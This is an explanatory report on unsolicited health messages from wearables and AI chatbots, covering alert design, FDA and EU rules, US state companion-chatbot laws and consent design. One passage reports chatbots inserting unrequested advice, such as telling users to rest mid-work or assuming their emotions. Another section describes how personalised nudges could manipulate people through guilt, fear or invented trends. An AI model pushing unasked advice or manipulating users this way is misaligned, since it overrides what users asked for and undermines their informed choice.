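# Unsolicited health messages from AI systems: safety and liability

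## What these messages are and how a system decides to send one

An unsolicited health message is a message about a person's body, mind or health habits that an AI system sends without anyone asking for it at that moment. It counts as unsolicited even if the person switched the feature on months earlier, because the system decides when to send it. Watches, phone apps and chatbots all send such messages, which range from warnings of possible high blood pressure to suggestions to take a walk or go to bed. A reminder that someone sets for nine in the evening is not unsolicited, because that person chose both the time and the subject.

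### One alert, from the sensor to the user

The high blood pressure alert on the Apple Watch is one example. A user turns it on in the iPhone's Health app after confirming that they are at least 22 and have never been diagnosed with hypertension (chronic high blood pressure). The watch's optical heart sensor then detects how the blood vessels respond to heartbeats, and an algorithm reviews the data in the background over 30-day periods, according to Apple's announcement of the feature's Canadian launch (Apple, 2025). Designers call this passive sensing because the user doesn't enter any data.

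If the algorithm finds consistent signs of hypertension, the user gets a "Possible Hypertension" notice. Apple advises recipients to measure their blood pressure with a separate cuff for seven days and discuss the results at their next medical appointment. If the algorithm finds no such signs, the user gets no notice and monitoring continues.

The process has five steps: the system receives data, it infers the user's state, it uses a rule or model to decide whether to send a message, a person or program supplies the wording, and the user acts or does not. Any step can fail even if the others work. A correct inference about high blood pressure does little for a person who never buys a cuff to measure it, and careful wording does not fix a wrong inference. Apple trained its algorithm for detecting possible hypertension on data from studies with more than 100,000 participants and validated it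 in a clinical study of more than 2,000. That work concerns the inference step and does not show how many people will go on to measure their blood pressure.

### The four parts of a decision

Designers of health apps distinguish "pull" support, which a person opens when they want it, from "push" support, which software starts. One well-developed push design is the just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), which uses current data about a person to decide when to send support and what kind to send. In *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions*, Dowling, Rodda and Merkouris (2023) explain how they built two JITAIs for people who want to gamble less, using a four-component framework by Inbal Nahum-Shani and colleagues.

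A decision point is a moment when the system chooses whether to send a message. Tailoring variables are the facts about the person's state or surroundings that determine that choice. Intervention options are the things the system could send, which vary in type, amount and format. Decision rules specify which option the system sends for each value of the tailoring variables. One of the two gambling apps, *GamblingLess: In-The-Moment*, has fairly full versions of all four. Apple's alert is much simpler but can be described in the same terms.

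| Component | *GamblingLess: In-The-Moment* | Apple Watch blood pressure alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision points | Three semi-random times a day | The end of each 30-day evaluation period |
| Tailoring variables | The person's own report of craving, confidence in resisting, and expectation that gambling will bring something good | The pattern in 30 days of optical heart sensor data |
| Intervention options | Psychological exercises that match the answers | A notification, or nothing |
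| Decision rules | Offer an exercise if the person is available and reports strong craving, low confidence or high expectations | Notify if the signs of hypertension are consistent |

A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is designed to reach people when they are vulnerable to a bad outcome, or open to a good change, and are also receptive, meaning able and willing to take in and use a message at that moment. People who need help are not always receptive. Someone driving past a casino, for example, may badly need help but be unable to read a message.

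The framework sets out what a designer needs to specify, but specifying it is harder. Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that existing theories of behaviour change do not describe how such states come and go in enough detail to determine which message to send and when. Their own rule shows the difficulty. Earlier studies, some by the same group, linked momentary craving and confidence to later gambling episodes but found no such link for momentary expectations. They still included expectations in the rule, partly because the studies suggested that expectations interact with the other factors.

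Collecting the data also burdens users. Answering questions three times a day takes effort. An older gambling app, *SPGeTTI*, avoided the questions by tracking the phone's location and sending a notification when the user was near a gambling venue. Gamblers in focus groups liked the idea but objected to the battery drain, and recruitment for the planned trial went so badly that only four people completed it.

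### When a model replaces the rule

A decision rule stays the same until its designers change it, whereas an adaptive algorithm revises its choices as results come in. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice of algorithm, the multi-armed bandit, and applies it to a programme for getting people to move more. At each step the algorithm picks one of *K* options, such as a morning prompt to walk, an evening prompt, or no prompt. It then receives a numerical reward, such as the number of steps the person takes over the next hour, and updates its estimate of that option's average reward. The goal is to maximise the total reward. Researchers measure the reward lost during learning as regret, which is the total reward the best option would have produced if chosen every time, minus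 the total the algorithm collected.

A contextual bandit also uses the circumstances at each step, so it can learn, for example, that a prompt works on a dry Saturday but not on a weekday morning.

The algorithm must sometimes try an option that currently looks worse in order to learn, so some of the messages a person receives are in effect experiments. It also optimises for whatever the designer chose to record as the reward. Steps are a reasonable measure of physical activity, but taps on a notification are a poor one, and an algorithm rewarded for taps will come to favour whatever people tap. Švihrová and colleagues point out that standard bandits assume an option's payoff stays constant, which is typically untrue in a programme meant to change behaviour. One remedy is to give more weight to recent results.

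A single large language model (LLM), a model that learns from text and can write messages, may interpret the data, select the topic and compose the words. The ability to interpret the data has to be developed. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* lists numerical reasoning over sleep and activity records among the abilities the company had to develop for its Gemini model. With an LLM, there may be no written decision rule to inspect.

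### Three families, and the products in use

The first family is alerts from wearables and their companion apps. These alerts concern a possible condition or a marked change in the body, are usually rare, and often advise the user to see a doctor. Apple has added more of them since the blood pressure alert. Apple (2026) announced that iOS 27 can notify users aged 40 and over if their logged menstrual cycles deviate in a way that suggests perimenopause, and will advise users who log bleeding after menopause to speak with their doctor. Google sells comparable "Health Guardian" features, which track changes in a person's health in the background and send notifications.

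The second family, coaching prompts, is about habits and comes far more often. Apple's newest watches calculate a readiness score from 0 to 10 using recent activity, sleep and overnight measurements, and attach one of four recommendations, from "Recover" to "Go For It". The score changes during the day as data come in. Apple has also redesigned its Health app to show personal suggestions, such as a better wind-down routine after several late nights. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 introduces Apple Health app overhaul, here’s what’s new*, reported on 16 September that the redesign was in a test version of the software.

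Google's equivalent is an LLM coach. Digital Health Insights' *Google Health Coach, Fitbit Air enter crowded market for health monitoring* (2026) dates the coach's worldwide release to subscribers, who pay $9.99 a month, to 19 May 2026. The coach answers questions and also shows unrequested insights in a "Today" tab.

OpenAI came to coaching prompts through a general chatbot. In September 2025 it released ChatGPT Pulse to subscribers on its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) said that ChatGPT did research overnight, based on a user's past chats and feedback, and delivered a set of cards the next day. Health was one of many subjects, and the examples included a quick, healthy dinner and the next steps in training for a triathlon. Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported Pulse's retirement in June 2026. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, attributes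 the change partly to a finding that proactive features are most useful when the user can steer them. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that the replacement lets users set up recurring tasks or have ChatGPT watch for changes. A briefing at a fixed hour is close to an ordinary request, but a watching task is less so because the user cannot know when it will produce a message.

A month later, OpenAI announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that users in the United States could link Apple Health and their medical records to the chatbot. According to the feature's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use the linked data to provide proactive updates, for example when new medical records sync or when it detects a new trend in the Apple Health data, subject to permission settings that the user can change. A laboratory result can therefore prompt a message before the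 user asks about it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Pro users in the United States have also been able, since 28 October, to receive unprompted text messages from a "dot", an agent that keeps working between conversations. OpenAI does not specify whether those texts will draw on health data.

Hospitals and insurers have an obvious use for the same technique, but the public arguments for it are still mostly predictions. In *AI agents and the next leap toward proactive, personalized health care*, Madan (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that detects a missed refill of a diabetes prescription, contacts the patient in ordinary language, and passes any worry about side effects or cost to the right department. Madan runs a company that sells AI personalisation to health plans, and he names no hospital that uses such an agent.

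The third family consists of remarks that a chatbot inserts into a conversation about something else. Some are useful and intended. Among early users of OpenAI's health feature, more than 70 percent of health-related conversations took place outside the dedicated health space, and the company now wants ChatGPT to consider a user's food allergy when it helps them choose a restaurant. Other remarks are unplanned. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of users whom Anthropic's chatbot Claude had advised to rest in the middle of their work, sometimes repeatedly. One reported getting this advice at 8:30 in the morning. Some users found it thoughtful, and others found it annoying.

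Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, called the behaviour a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. Outside experts told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cause might be phrases that recur in the training text, hidden instructions to the model, or a tendency to wrap up when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can handle. None of these explanations is confirmed. Nobody outside the company can identify a rule or decision point behind the remark, because it may or may not appear in any given reply.

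OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.2 Instant, which made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When a user asked why they could not find love in San Francisco, the reply began by saying they were not broken. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a successor that used fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." The company had to release a new model to reduce these phrases, whereas the maker of a watch alert can change the alert's wording or threshold.

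### How an unasked message differs from an answer

OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Someone who asks about chest pain has reported a symptom, has chosen when to discuss it, and can correct a misunderstanding in the next message. An unsolicited message starts without these advantages. The system has to infer a reason to send it, and it may arrive while the recipient is at work or at a funeral.

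The best argument for sending these messages is that people who haven't reported a problem may still have one. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so the people who would gain most from a warning have no reason to ask for one. OpenAI made a similar argument when it launched Pulse, saying that a chatbot that only answers questions is limited by what its users know to ask.

A system that contacts people without complaints will contact many who are well. In a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jordana Cohen and colleagues used a national health survey to estimate how Apple's blood pressure alert would perform among American adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. HealthDay's *Apple watch may not identify all individuals with undiagnosed hypertension* reports the estimates by age. About 14 in 100 people under 30 in this group have hypertension. Among those who receive an alert,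 the figure is 47 in 100, so slightly more than half of the young people alerted do not have the condition. The alert is much more informative for people aged 60 or over, as 81 in 100 recipients have hypertension. Across all ages the figure is 69 in 100, or roughly 450,000 mistaken alerts for every million correct ones.

Someone who has switched on a monitor may also take a month without alerts as a good result, whereas no reply from a chatbot means nothing to someone who hasn't asked it a question. The University of Pennsylvania, where Cohen works, notes that nearly 59 percent of people with undiagnosed hypertension in the underlying validation data did not receive an alert. For someone aged 60 or over, the absence of an alert lowers the probability of hypertension only from 45 to 34 percent. Apple also warns that not everyone with hypertension will receive a notification.

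Cohen and colleagues expect that some people who have hypertension but get no alert will be falsely reassured. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* raises the same concern, along with needless anxiety among people who do get an alert. Both are predictions about behaviour. Cohen's team based their letter on survey and validation data and did not track what watch owners thought or did. According to University of Utah Health (2026), the team's next studies will estimate how many American adults would receive a false alarm, or no alert despite having the condition, by region, income and education. Finding out what people conclude when they get no alert would need a different kind of study.

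## Checking what regulators let the message say

Apple's blood pressure alert is a medical device under United States rules because it names a condition, hypertension. A watch alert that mentions only that a check-up may be helpful can sometimes avoid that classification. The classification determines how specific the wording can be and how much evidence a regulator will want, so a builder should settle it before designing anything else.

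### The American test

Under federal law, a software function is not a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *General Wellness* (2026) on 6 January to replace a 2019 version. The guidance explains how the agency interprets that exclusion and which other low-risk products it does not intend to regulate. It binds neither the agency nor the public. The FDA did not ask for comments before issuing it, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

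The document closes with three questions, which a builder can work through in order:

1. Does the product make claims only about general health or a healthy activity, such as sleep, fitness, weight or stress, without mentioning a disease? If yes, go to question 3.
2. If the product does mention a disease, does it claim only that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" a chronic condition, and is that link generally accepted? If no, the guidance does not cover the product.
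3. Is the product low risk? Anything that pierces the skin or sits inside the body fails, and so does technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific regulatory controls.

A product that passes is "likely" a general wellness product, so the builder still has to check it against the rest of the text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that passes under question 1 falls outside the legal definition of a device. If it passes under question 2, it relies on enforcement discretion, which means the FDA chooses not to apply the device rules. The FDA can reverse that choice by issuing new guidance, but only Congress can change the definition.

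Two of the FDA's examples are apps that send unsolicited health messages. One reminds users to keep their skin out of the sun when ultraviolet levels are high, which may help reduce the risk of skin cancer. The other logs food and alerts the user, a relative or a clinician to unhealthy eating. Both qualify, so sending an alert does not in itself disqualify an app.

### Measurements, and what takes a product over the line

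The FDA sets further conditions for products that use a non-invasive sensor to estimate measures such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation, blood glucose or heart rate variability. The product must be intended only for wellness, must not substitute for an authorised device, and must not prompt specific clinical action. If it shows numbers that look like clinical readings, the maker must have validated them. Within those limits, it may display values, trends and personal baselines, and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. A wristband that reports sleep, pulse rate and blood pressure to help people judge their recovery qualifies if its blood pressure values are valid, but a glucose sensor with microneedles does not qualify because it pierces the skin.

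The guidance changed the FDA's position on blood pressure. In July 2025 the agency sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, stating that blood pressure readings are "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension". A lawyer interviewed for MedTech Dive's *FDA guidance eases wearables oversight. But experts have questions about what’s next* said the guidance signals pretty clearly that the agency no longer holds that view. Budhraja (2026), writing on the blog of a health data vendor, reports that the FDA closed the letter in June 2026 after WHOOP modified the product and its labelling. STAT's *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight* names Oura and Samsung among the companies that took advantage of the change.

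Any one of the following, in the labelling, advertising, interface or functionality, takes a product out of the wellness category:

- a reference to a specific disease, clinical condition or diagnostic threshold;
- an alert or prompt that recommends or requires specific clinical action or medical management;
- treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical management;
- a claim of clinical accuracy, "medical grade" quality or equivalence to an authorised device;
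- a stated purpose of diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease.

The first item seems to conflict with question 2, which allows a product to mention high blood pressure or type 2 diabetes. The FDA does not explain how the two fit together. Because the list appears in the passage on body measurements, the cautious reading is that a product may name a disease in general lifestyle advice but not in a message triggered by a measurement.

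The FDA permits one message that comes close to medical advice. When a reading falls outside the range appropriate for general wellness use, the product may tell the user that evaluation by a healthcare professional may be helpful. The notice must not name a disease or condition, or call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic. It also must not include a clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation, or be part of ongoing alerts or monitoring meant to manage a disease.

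### One finding in three wordings

Suppose a wristband records that someone's sleeping heart rate has been about ten beats a minute above its usual level for five nights. A company could report this in at least three ways.

| Wording | Likely status in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| "Your heart rate was higher than usual overnight this week. An easier day and an earlier night may help you recover." | General wellness |
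| "Your overnight heart rate has been outside your usual range for five nights. A check with a health professional may be helpful." | General wellness, if it meets the limits on the permitted notice |
| "Your overnight heart rate suggests atrial fibrillation. Arrange an ECG this week." | Medical device |

The first message compares the user with their own baseline and ties the result to recovery, both of which the FDA allows. It mentions no disease, and an optical sensor on the wrist is low risk. The company can still lose the exemption if it promises on its app store page to catch infections early, because that gives the product a medical purpose even though the message is the same.

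Whether the second wording is allowed depends on the details. "Outside your usual range" describes a departure from a personal baseline, but "abnormally high" would break one of the FDA's limits. The FDA gives no numbers, so the company also needs a reason for treating ten extra beats as outside the wellness range. If the notice arrives every morning for a month, it starts to look like ongoing monitoring, and the company will have to explain what the monitoring is for.

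The third wording names atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and directs the user to a specific test, an electrocardiogram (ECG). Either would be enough to disqualify it. Without the name, the message would still prompt a specific clinical action. Softening that prompt too might not help if the company built its algorithm to find the condition, because the FDA excludes products whose purpose is screening or alerting for a disease, and it considers functionality as well as text.

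This is harder to control when an LLM writes the messages. A fixed template stays in its row of the table, but a model that writes each message afresh can move from the first row to the third with a single sentence, or in its next reply if the user asks what might be causing the change. The guidance does not mention AI, so it makes no exception for text that the company never approved. A sensible builder classifies everything the model may write about the finding, including its replies.

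Developers should have a written record of their regulatory reasoning before anyone asks for it. NIH's *FDAs Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024) advises innovators to document thoroughly how they concluded that enforcement discretion covers their product. An article in the National Law Review recommends reviewing notifications, in-app text, dashboards and marketing together, before launch and before each major update.

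### Advice addressed to patients

A second exclusion in federal law covers some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Two of its four conditions are that the recommendations go to a healthcare professional and that the professional can independently review the basis for them. Messages to patients don't meet the first of these, so they don't qualify even if the app explains its reasoning to the patient. According to the FDA text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software functions that provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

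The sentence does not turn every walking prompt into a device, because the wellness exclusion is a separate provision, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other digital health policies still apply to software for patients. Under one of those policies, *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the FDA does not expect a premarket submission for low-risk software that helps patients manage their own disease without giving specific treatment suggestions. An app could therefore encourage a person with diabetes to log meals. The FDA's list of devices does include software that calculates that person's insulin dose and software that analyses signals from wearables to detect a heart attack.

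Software that sends its finding to a clinician instead of the patient can still fall under the device rules. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses a pattern of repeated measurements from a medical sensor. The FDA's example is a program that reads hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate and alerts a professional when a patient deteriorates. But a tool that uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to give the clinician a list of follow-up options can stay outside the rules.

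### Whether the policy makes warnings worse

Scott Danzis, a partner at the law firm Covington, raised the main objection in comments to MedTech Dive. If a notification says you should talk to your doctor, he asked, "about what?" Someone who gets Apple's alert can buy a cuff and measure their blood pressure, but if a message says only that a professional might be helpful, both the recipient and the doctor have to work out what to ask.

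The policy also gives companies a reason to prefer the less useful message, because naming a condition subjects a product to the device rules, which it may avoid by omitting the name. None of the four limits on the permitted notice concerns accuracy, so a company does not have to show how often the notice goes to people who are well. The FDA says that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. Amanda Johnston, a lawyer at Gardner Law, doubts that consumers can always tell such products from ones the agency has authorised.

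Supporters reply that the old boundary was unclear and that the products it held back were mostly harmless. René Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, said in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* that the change significantly clarifies the line and that he expects many new wellness tools within two years. Dr. Nieva, a physician, said in MDLinx's *Why the FDA’s new digital health guidance has physicians on edge* that he sees little harm in technology that stays within the guidance, since the FDA will still oversee products that claim to affect diseases or that people use to adjust medication. Other lawyers think both camps exaggerate. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* describes more flexibility in certain areas rather than a wholesale revision.

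The case for lighter rules is strong for the first wording above, because a bad suggestion to go to bed early does little harm and a full device review of it would be a waste. The case is weaker for the second wording, which can send a healthy person to a clinic or leave a sick one puzzled. The ban on disease names helps there, since a company with an unproven algorithm should not tell people they may have atrial fibrillation. But a requirement to publish the notice's false alarm rate would have addressed the same worry without making the message vague. Danzis and Quashie both spoke within weeks of the guidance, before anyone could have measured what people do after receiving these notices.

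### The European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the manufacturer gives the product. Software is a medical device if it is meant for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. The first wording in the table would normally fall on the lifestyle side and the third on the medical side. The second is less certain in Europe, because the regulation has no counterpart to the FDA's permitted notice. A manufacturer whose product tracks heart rate to tell people when to see a doctor will have some difficulty arguing that the product is not monitoring for disease.

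Once software counts as a device, Rule 11 of the EU medical device rules sets its risk class. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An outside body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it is sold. The European Commission proposed changes to the medical device rules in December 2025, so a builder should check the current wording of Rule 11.

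The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also applies. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour. The ban applies where the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act also bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An honest prompt to take a walk is persuasion and falls well outside these bans. An app that invented a worrying trend to stop someone from cancelling a subscription would be much closer to a banned practice, although a regulator would still have to show actual or likely significant harm.

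The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Guessing someone's mood from the words they type is therefore outside the definition, and the preamble also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A bedtime prompt based on tiredness is not emotion recognition, but a message that someone seems angry, based on their pulse, would be. The Act prohibits these systems in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, that exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work, which seriously limits employers' wellness programmes. Elsewhere emotion recognition is lawful but counts as high-risk, with duties that include risk management, data quality and human oversight.

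In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the bans above in place, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that most transparency duties kept their original date.

| Applies from | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation, and on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or are subject to emotion recognition |
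| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices that need outside assessment |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when its duties take effect, they apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A company that updates its model often should not count on that exception. Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The medical device rules already apply despite the later dates, and the separate Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injuries.

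### When the law requires a message

Some US states require chatbot operators to interrupt their users. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a clear notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction. Under the enacted wording in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the notice reminds the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. This is the simplest kind of unsolicited health message, because a timer triggers it and the system infers nothing about the user's state.

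New York's law does not require a break reminder, though it is often grouped with California's. Under the section published in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), an operator must tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. It must also repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, presents this as a way to "interrupt extended use", but an operator can comply without mentioning rest. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes a longer notice, which states that the program cannot feel human emotions. The statute does not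 require this, so a builder should work from the statute.

Whether a health coach is a companion under New York law depends partly on its unsolicited messages. The definition covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* lists the exclusions, including customer service systems and those used primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The law probably doesn't cover a coach that reports step counts, but it may well cover one that remembers last week's argument with a partner and asks each evening how the user is feeling. If it does, the operator would also need the crisis protocol that both states require. The New York attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000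 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

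## Asking permission and letting people stop

Regulators control the content of health messages, but only recipients can decide whether to get them. People usually decide on a set-up screen, weeks or months before the first message, so the screen has to describe the messages well enough that none comes as a surprise.

### What a person has to agree to

The wristband in the earlier example detected that someone's sleeping heart rate had been high for five nights. Before the company sends a message about this, the wearer should have agreed to:

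- the data the system uses, here heart rate during sleep;
- the inferences it draws, such as poor recovery or a possible illness;
- the kinds of message it sends, such as a tip about rest or a suggestion to see a professional;
- the channel, which might be the wrist, the phone's lock screen, email or text;
- the other people who may see the data or the message.

When a company asks for permission to use health data, the easiest thing to leave out is what it will infer from that data. Alcohol and pregnancy can both raise a resting heart rate, so someone who shares this measurement to plan their running also shares evidence about whether they drink or are pregnant. If the company intends to comment on drinking, it should say so at the start, because permission to "personalise your experience" doesn't cover such comments.

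The channel partly determines who sees a message. The NHS's *Managing notifications* warns that anyone using the NHS App on a shared device may see the owner's notifications. A builder can reduce the risk by showing only "You have a new health message" until the user unlocks the phone.

An AI system needs separate permissions to read someone's data and to interrupt them. A person may want a chatbot to know their cholesterol results when they ask for a recipe, but not want it to announce the next results while they are at work. Another may welcome a reminder to walk every afternoon but refuse to share their location. If a single switch controls both permissions, the first person has to accept the interruptions or give up recipes suited to their cholesterol.

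Asking for every permission at once produces a long form that few people will read. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, propose asking in stages, based on how sensitive the information is. Consent at sign-up covers general health questions. If a user mentions a mental health problem that is not a crisis, the system asks before keeping what they said. If they ignore the question, the conversation continues without routine storage. In a crisis, the system offers help first, without asking for permission. Keeping a long-running personal history requires explicit permission, and the system deletes the record if the user does not renew that permission. A blanket agreement at sign-up cannot override the limits on passing data to advertisers and data brokers.

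Liu and Liu describe much of their framework as conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether people understand such requests better. They also acknowledge that software must read a message to classify it, so a general chatbot might have to scan every conversation for health content. But the timing is worth adopting because it lets users see what they are agreeing to. For example, an app could wait until it has its first finding about sleep and then ask, the next time the user opens it, whether they want to hear about such findings.

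Permission also becomes outdated. *Centering Lived Experience in Developing Digital Interventions for Suicide and Self-injurious Behaviors* (Kruzan, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2021) advises researchers who study self-harm and suicide to remind participants of their right to withdraw if a study lasts more than one session. A watch may monitor its owner for years, which is a stronger reason to remind them that they can stop.

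### The default in ChatGPT's Health settings

When OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT in July 2026, the chatbot asked by default before using connected records or Apple Health data to personalise a response. Users could approve each request or choose to always allow access. Since 14 September, new connections have instead followed the user's global setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. The default is "Allow low-risk actions". OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains the setting's four levels.

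| Setting | Reading connected data | Taking actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Does not ask | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions (the default) | Does not ask | Does low-risk things without asking; may ask about riskier ones or refuse them |
| Allow all actions | Does not ask | Does anything the plugin supports without asking |

The global menu does not offer "Allow all actions", so users can't accidentally apply that setting to their medical records through it. Under the default, ChatGPT may still ask before a sensitive step, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data.

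OpenAI's reason for the change was that more than 70 percent of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. This is a reasonable argument, since connecting a hospital account takes several deliberate steps and people who see the same request every day soon approve it without reading. But up to 30 percent had not made that choice, and new users who would rather be asked now have to find the setting and change it. A global setting that someone picked with their calendar in mind also applies to their laboratory results, unless they change it for Health.

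The larger problem is that none of the four levels addresses whether ChatGPT may interrupt the user. The 70 percent agreed to let ChatGPT use their data without asking, but that does not mean they want a message when a new record arrives. OpenAI's instructions for Health do not describe a switch that stops these proactive updates while keeping the data connected. "Always ask" might stop them, though OpenAI does not explain whether ChatGPT would then send an unprompted request for permission instead. *How to stop ChatGPT notifications*, a Dave's Computer Tips guide from before the July launch, shows separate switches for tasks, group chats and recommendations, each with a choice of push or email. OpenAI could fix most of this by adding a health category to that menu and asking users, when they connect an account, whether they want these updates.

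Changing a permission does not disconnect the source of the health data, which the user has to do separately. Once the user disconnects it, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already quoted in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also form memories from health conversations, though not directly from the synced data. Someone who disconnects Apple Health in March could therefore still get a remark in April about the bad sleep they discussed in February.

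OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) allows a limited number of authorised staff and service providers to access users' health data to improve model safety, unless the user opts out. OpenAI may also disclose the data to vendors, in a business transaction or to meet a legal obligation. It does not sell the data or use connected records to train its foundation models or target advertising. The "dot" agent's texts pass through another company, Linq, and the agent has the same memory and plugins by text as in the app. Users who have already linked medical records should be told both facts when they turn on texting.

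### Nudges that adapt to the person

*Nudge* (2008), by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, makes the best-known case for influencing people without compelling them. It defines a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. People must also be able to avoid it with little effort or expense. For example, a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level nudges its customers, who can still choose cake. Thaler and Sunstein argue that the cafeteria has to arrange the food somehow, so it may as well do so in a way that leaves customers better off by their own standards.

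Part of that argument fails for unsolicited messages. A cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, but an app doesn't have to send a message, so its maker needs a reason to interrupt people.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung raised a deeper objection in a 2017 article that introduced the term "hypernudge". Fruit displayed to nudge customers sits in the same place for everyone, and any customer can notice it and complain. A data-driven system can rearrange the choice for each person and keep adjusting it as new data arrive, which makes its influence more powerful and harder to detect. Yeung argues that notice and individual consent do not make this influence legitimate, particularly when commercial interests drive it. Her argument is conceptual and does not measure how much such systems change people's behavior.

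At 10:40 in the evening, an AI system might send the message "You've slept under six hours three nights in a row. Going to bed now would help." This easily passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, since the recipient can ignore it without penalty and many would agree with it the next morning. It is also easier to notice than a nudge such as the placement of a fruit bowl.

The recipient can't see how the system chose the message and has no other versions to compare it with. A contextual bandit might have tried several and learned that this person complies when the message mentions their children, or when it arrives after a bad day. Yeung's objection applies to this hidden selection, even if every word of the message is true.

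The gambling app described earlier is a harder case because it intervenes when craving is strong and confidence is low. A betting company could use the same signals to send a free bet. Both would reach people at their weakest, but the app's users asked for help to gamble less, and some may want that help most when they are least able to ask for it. I think consent justifies more here than Yeung allows, provided the company keeps to the purpose the person agreed to. For example, someone who agrees to get help sleeping has not agreed to let the company use their tiredness to sell them a subscription.

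The bedtime message can meet both standards if its maker discloses the goal, explains on request why the message came at that moment, and limits what the algorithm may vary. The algorithm can reasonably adjust timing and length, but not guilt or fear. The company can test a message by asking whether it would be willing to print the reason for sending it underneath. "You have slept badly since Monday" would pass this test, but "You usually obey when we mention your children" would fail, even though it might fall well short of the harmful manipulation that the EU's AI Act bans.

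### Automated calls and texts in the United States

The law depends on how a message is delivered. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) and the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a caller generally needs prior express consent to reach a mobile phone with an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice. Emergencies are exempt, and most marketing needs written consent. The FCC ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so an AI health coach that phones its users and speaks to them needs their consent.

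The rules are less clear for texts. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment counts as an automatic dialling system only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. An AI coach that texts its own subscribers from a stored list probably doesn't use one. These rules don't cover ordinary app notifications, which are neither calls nor texts.

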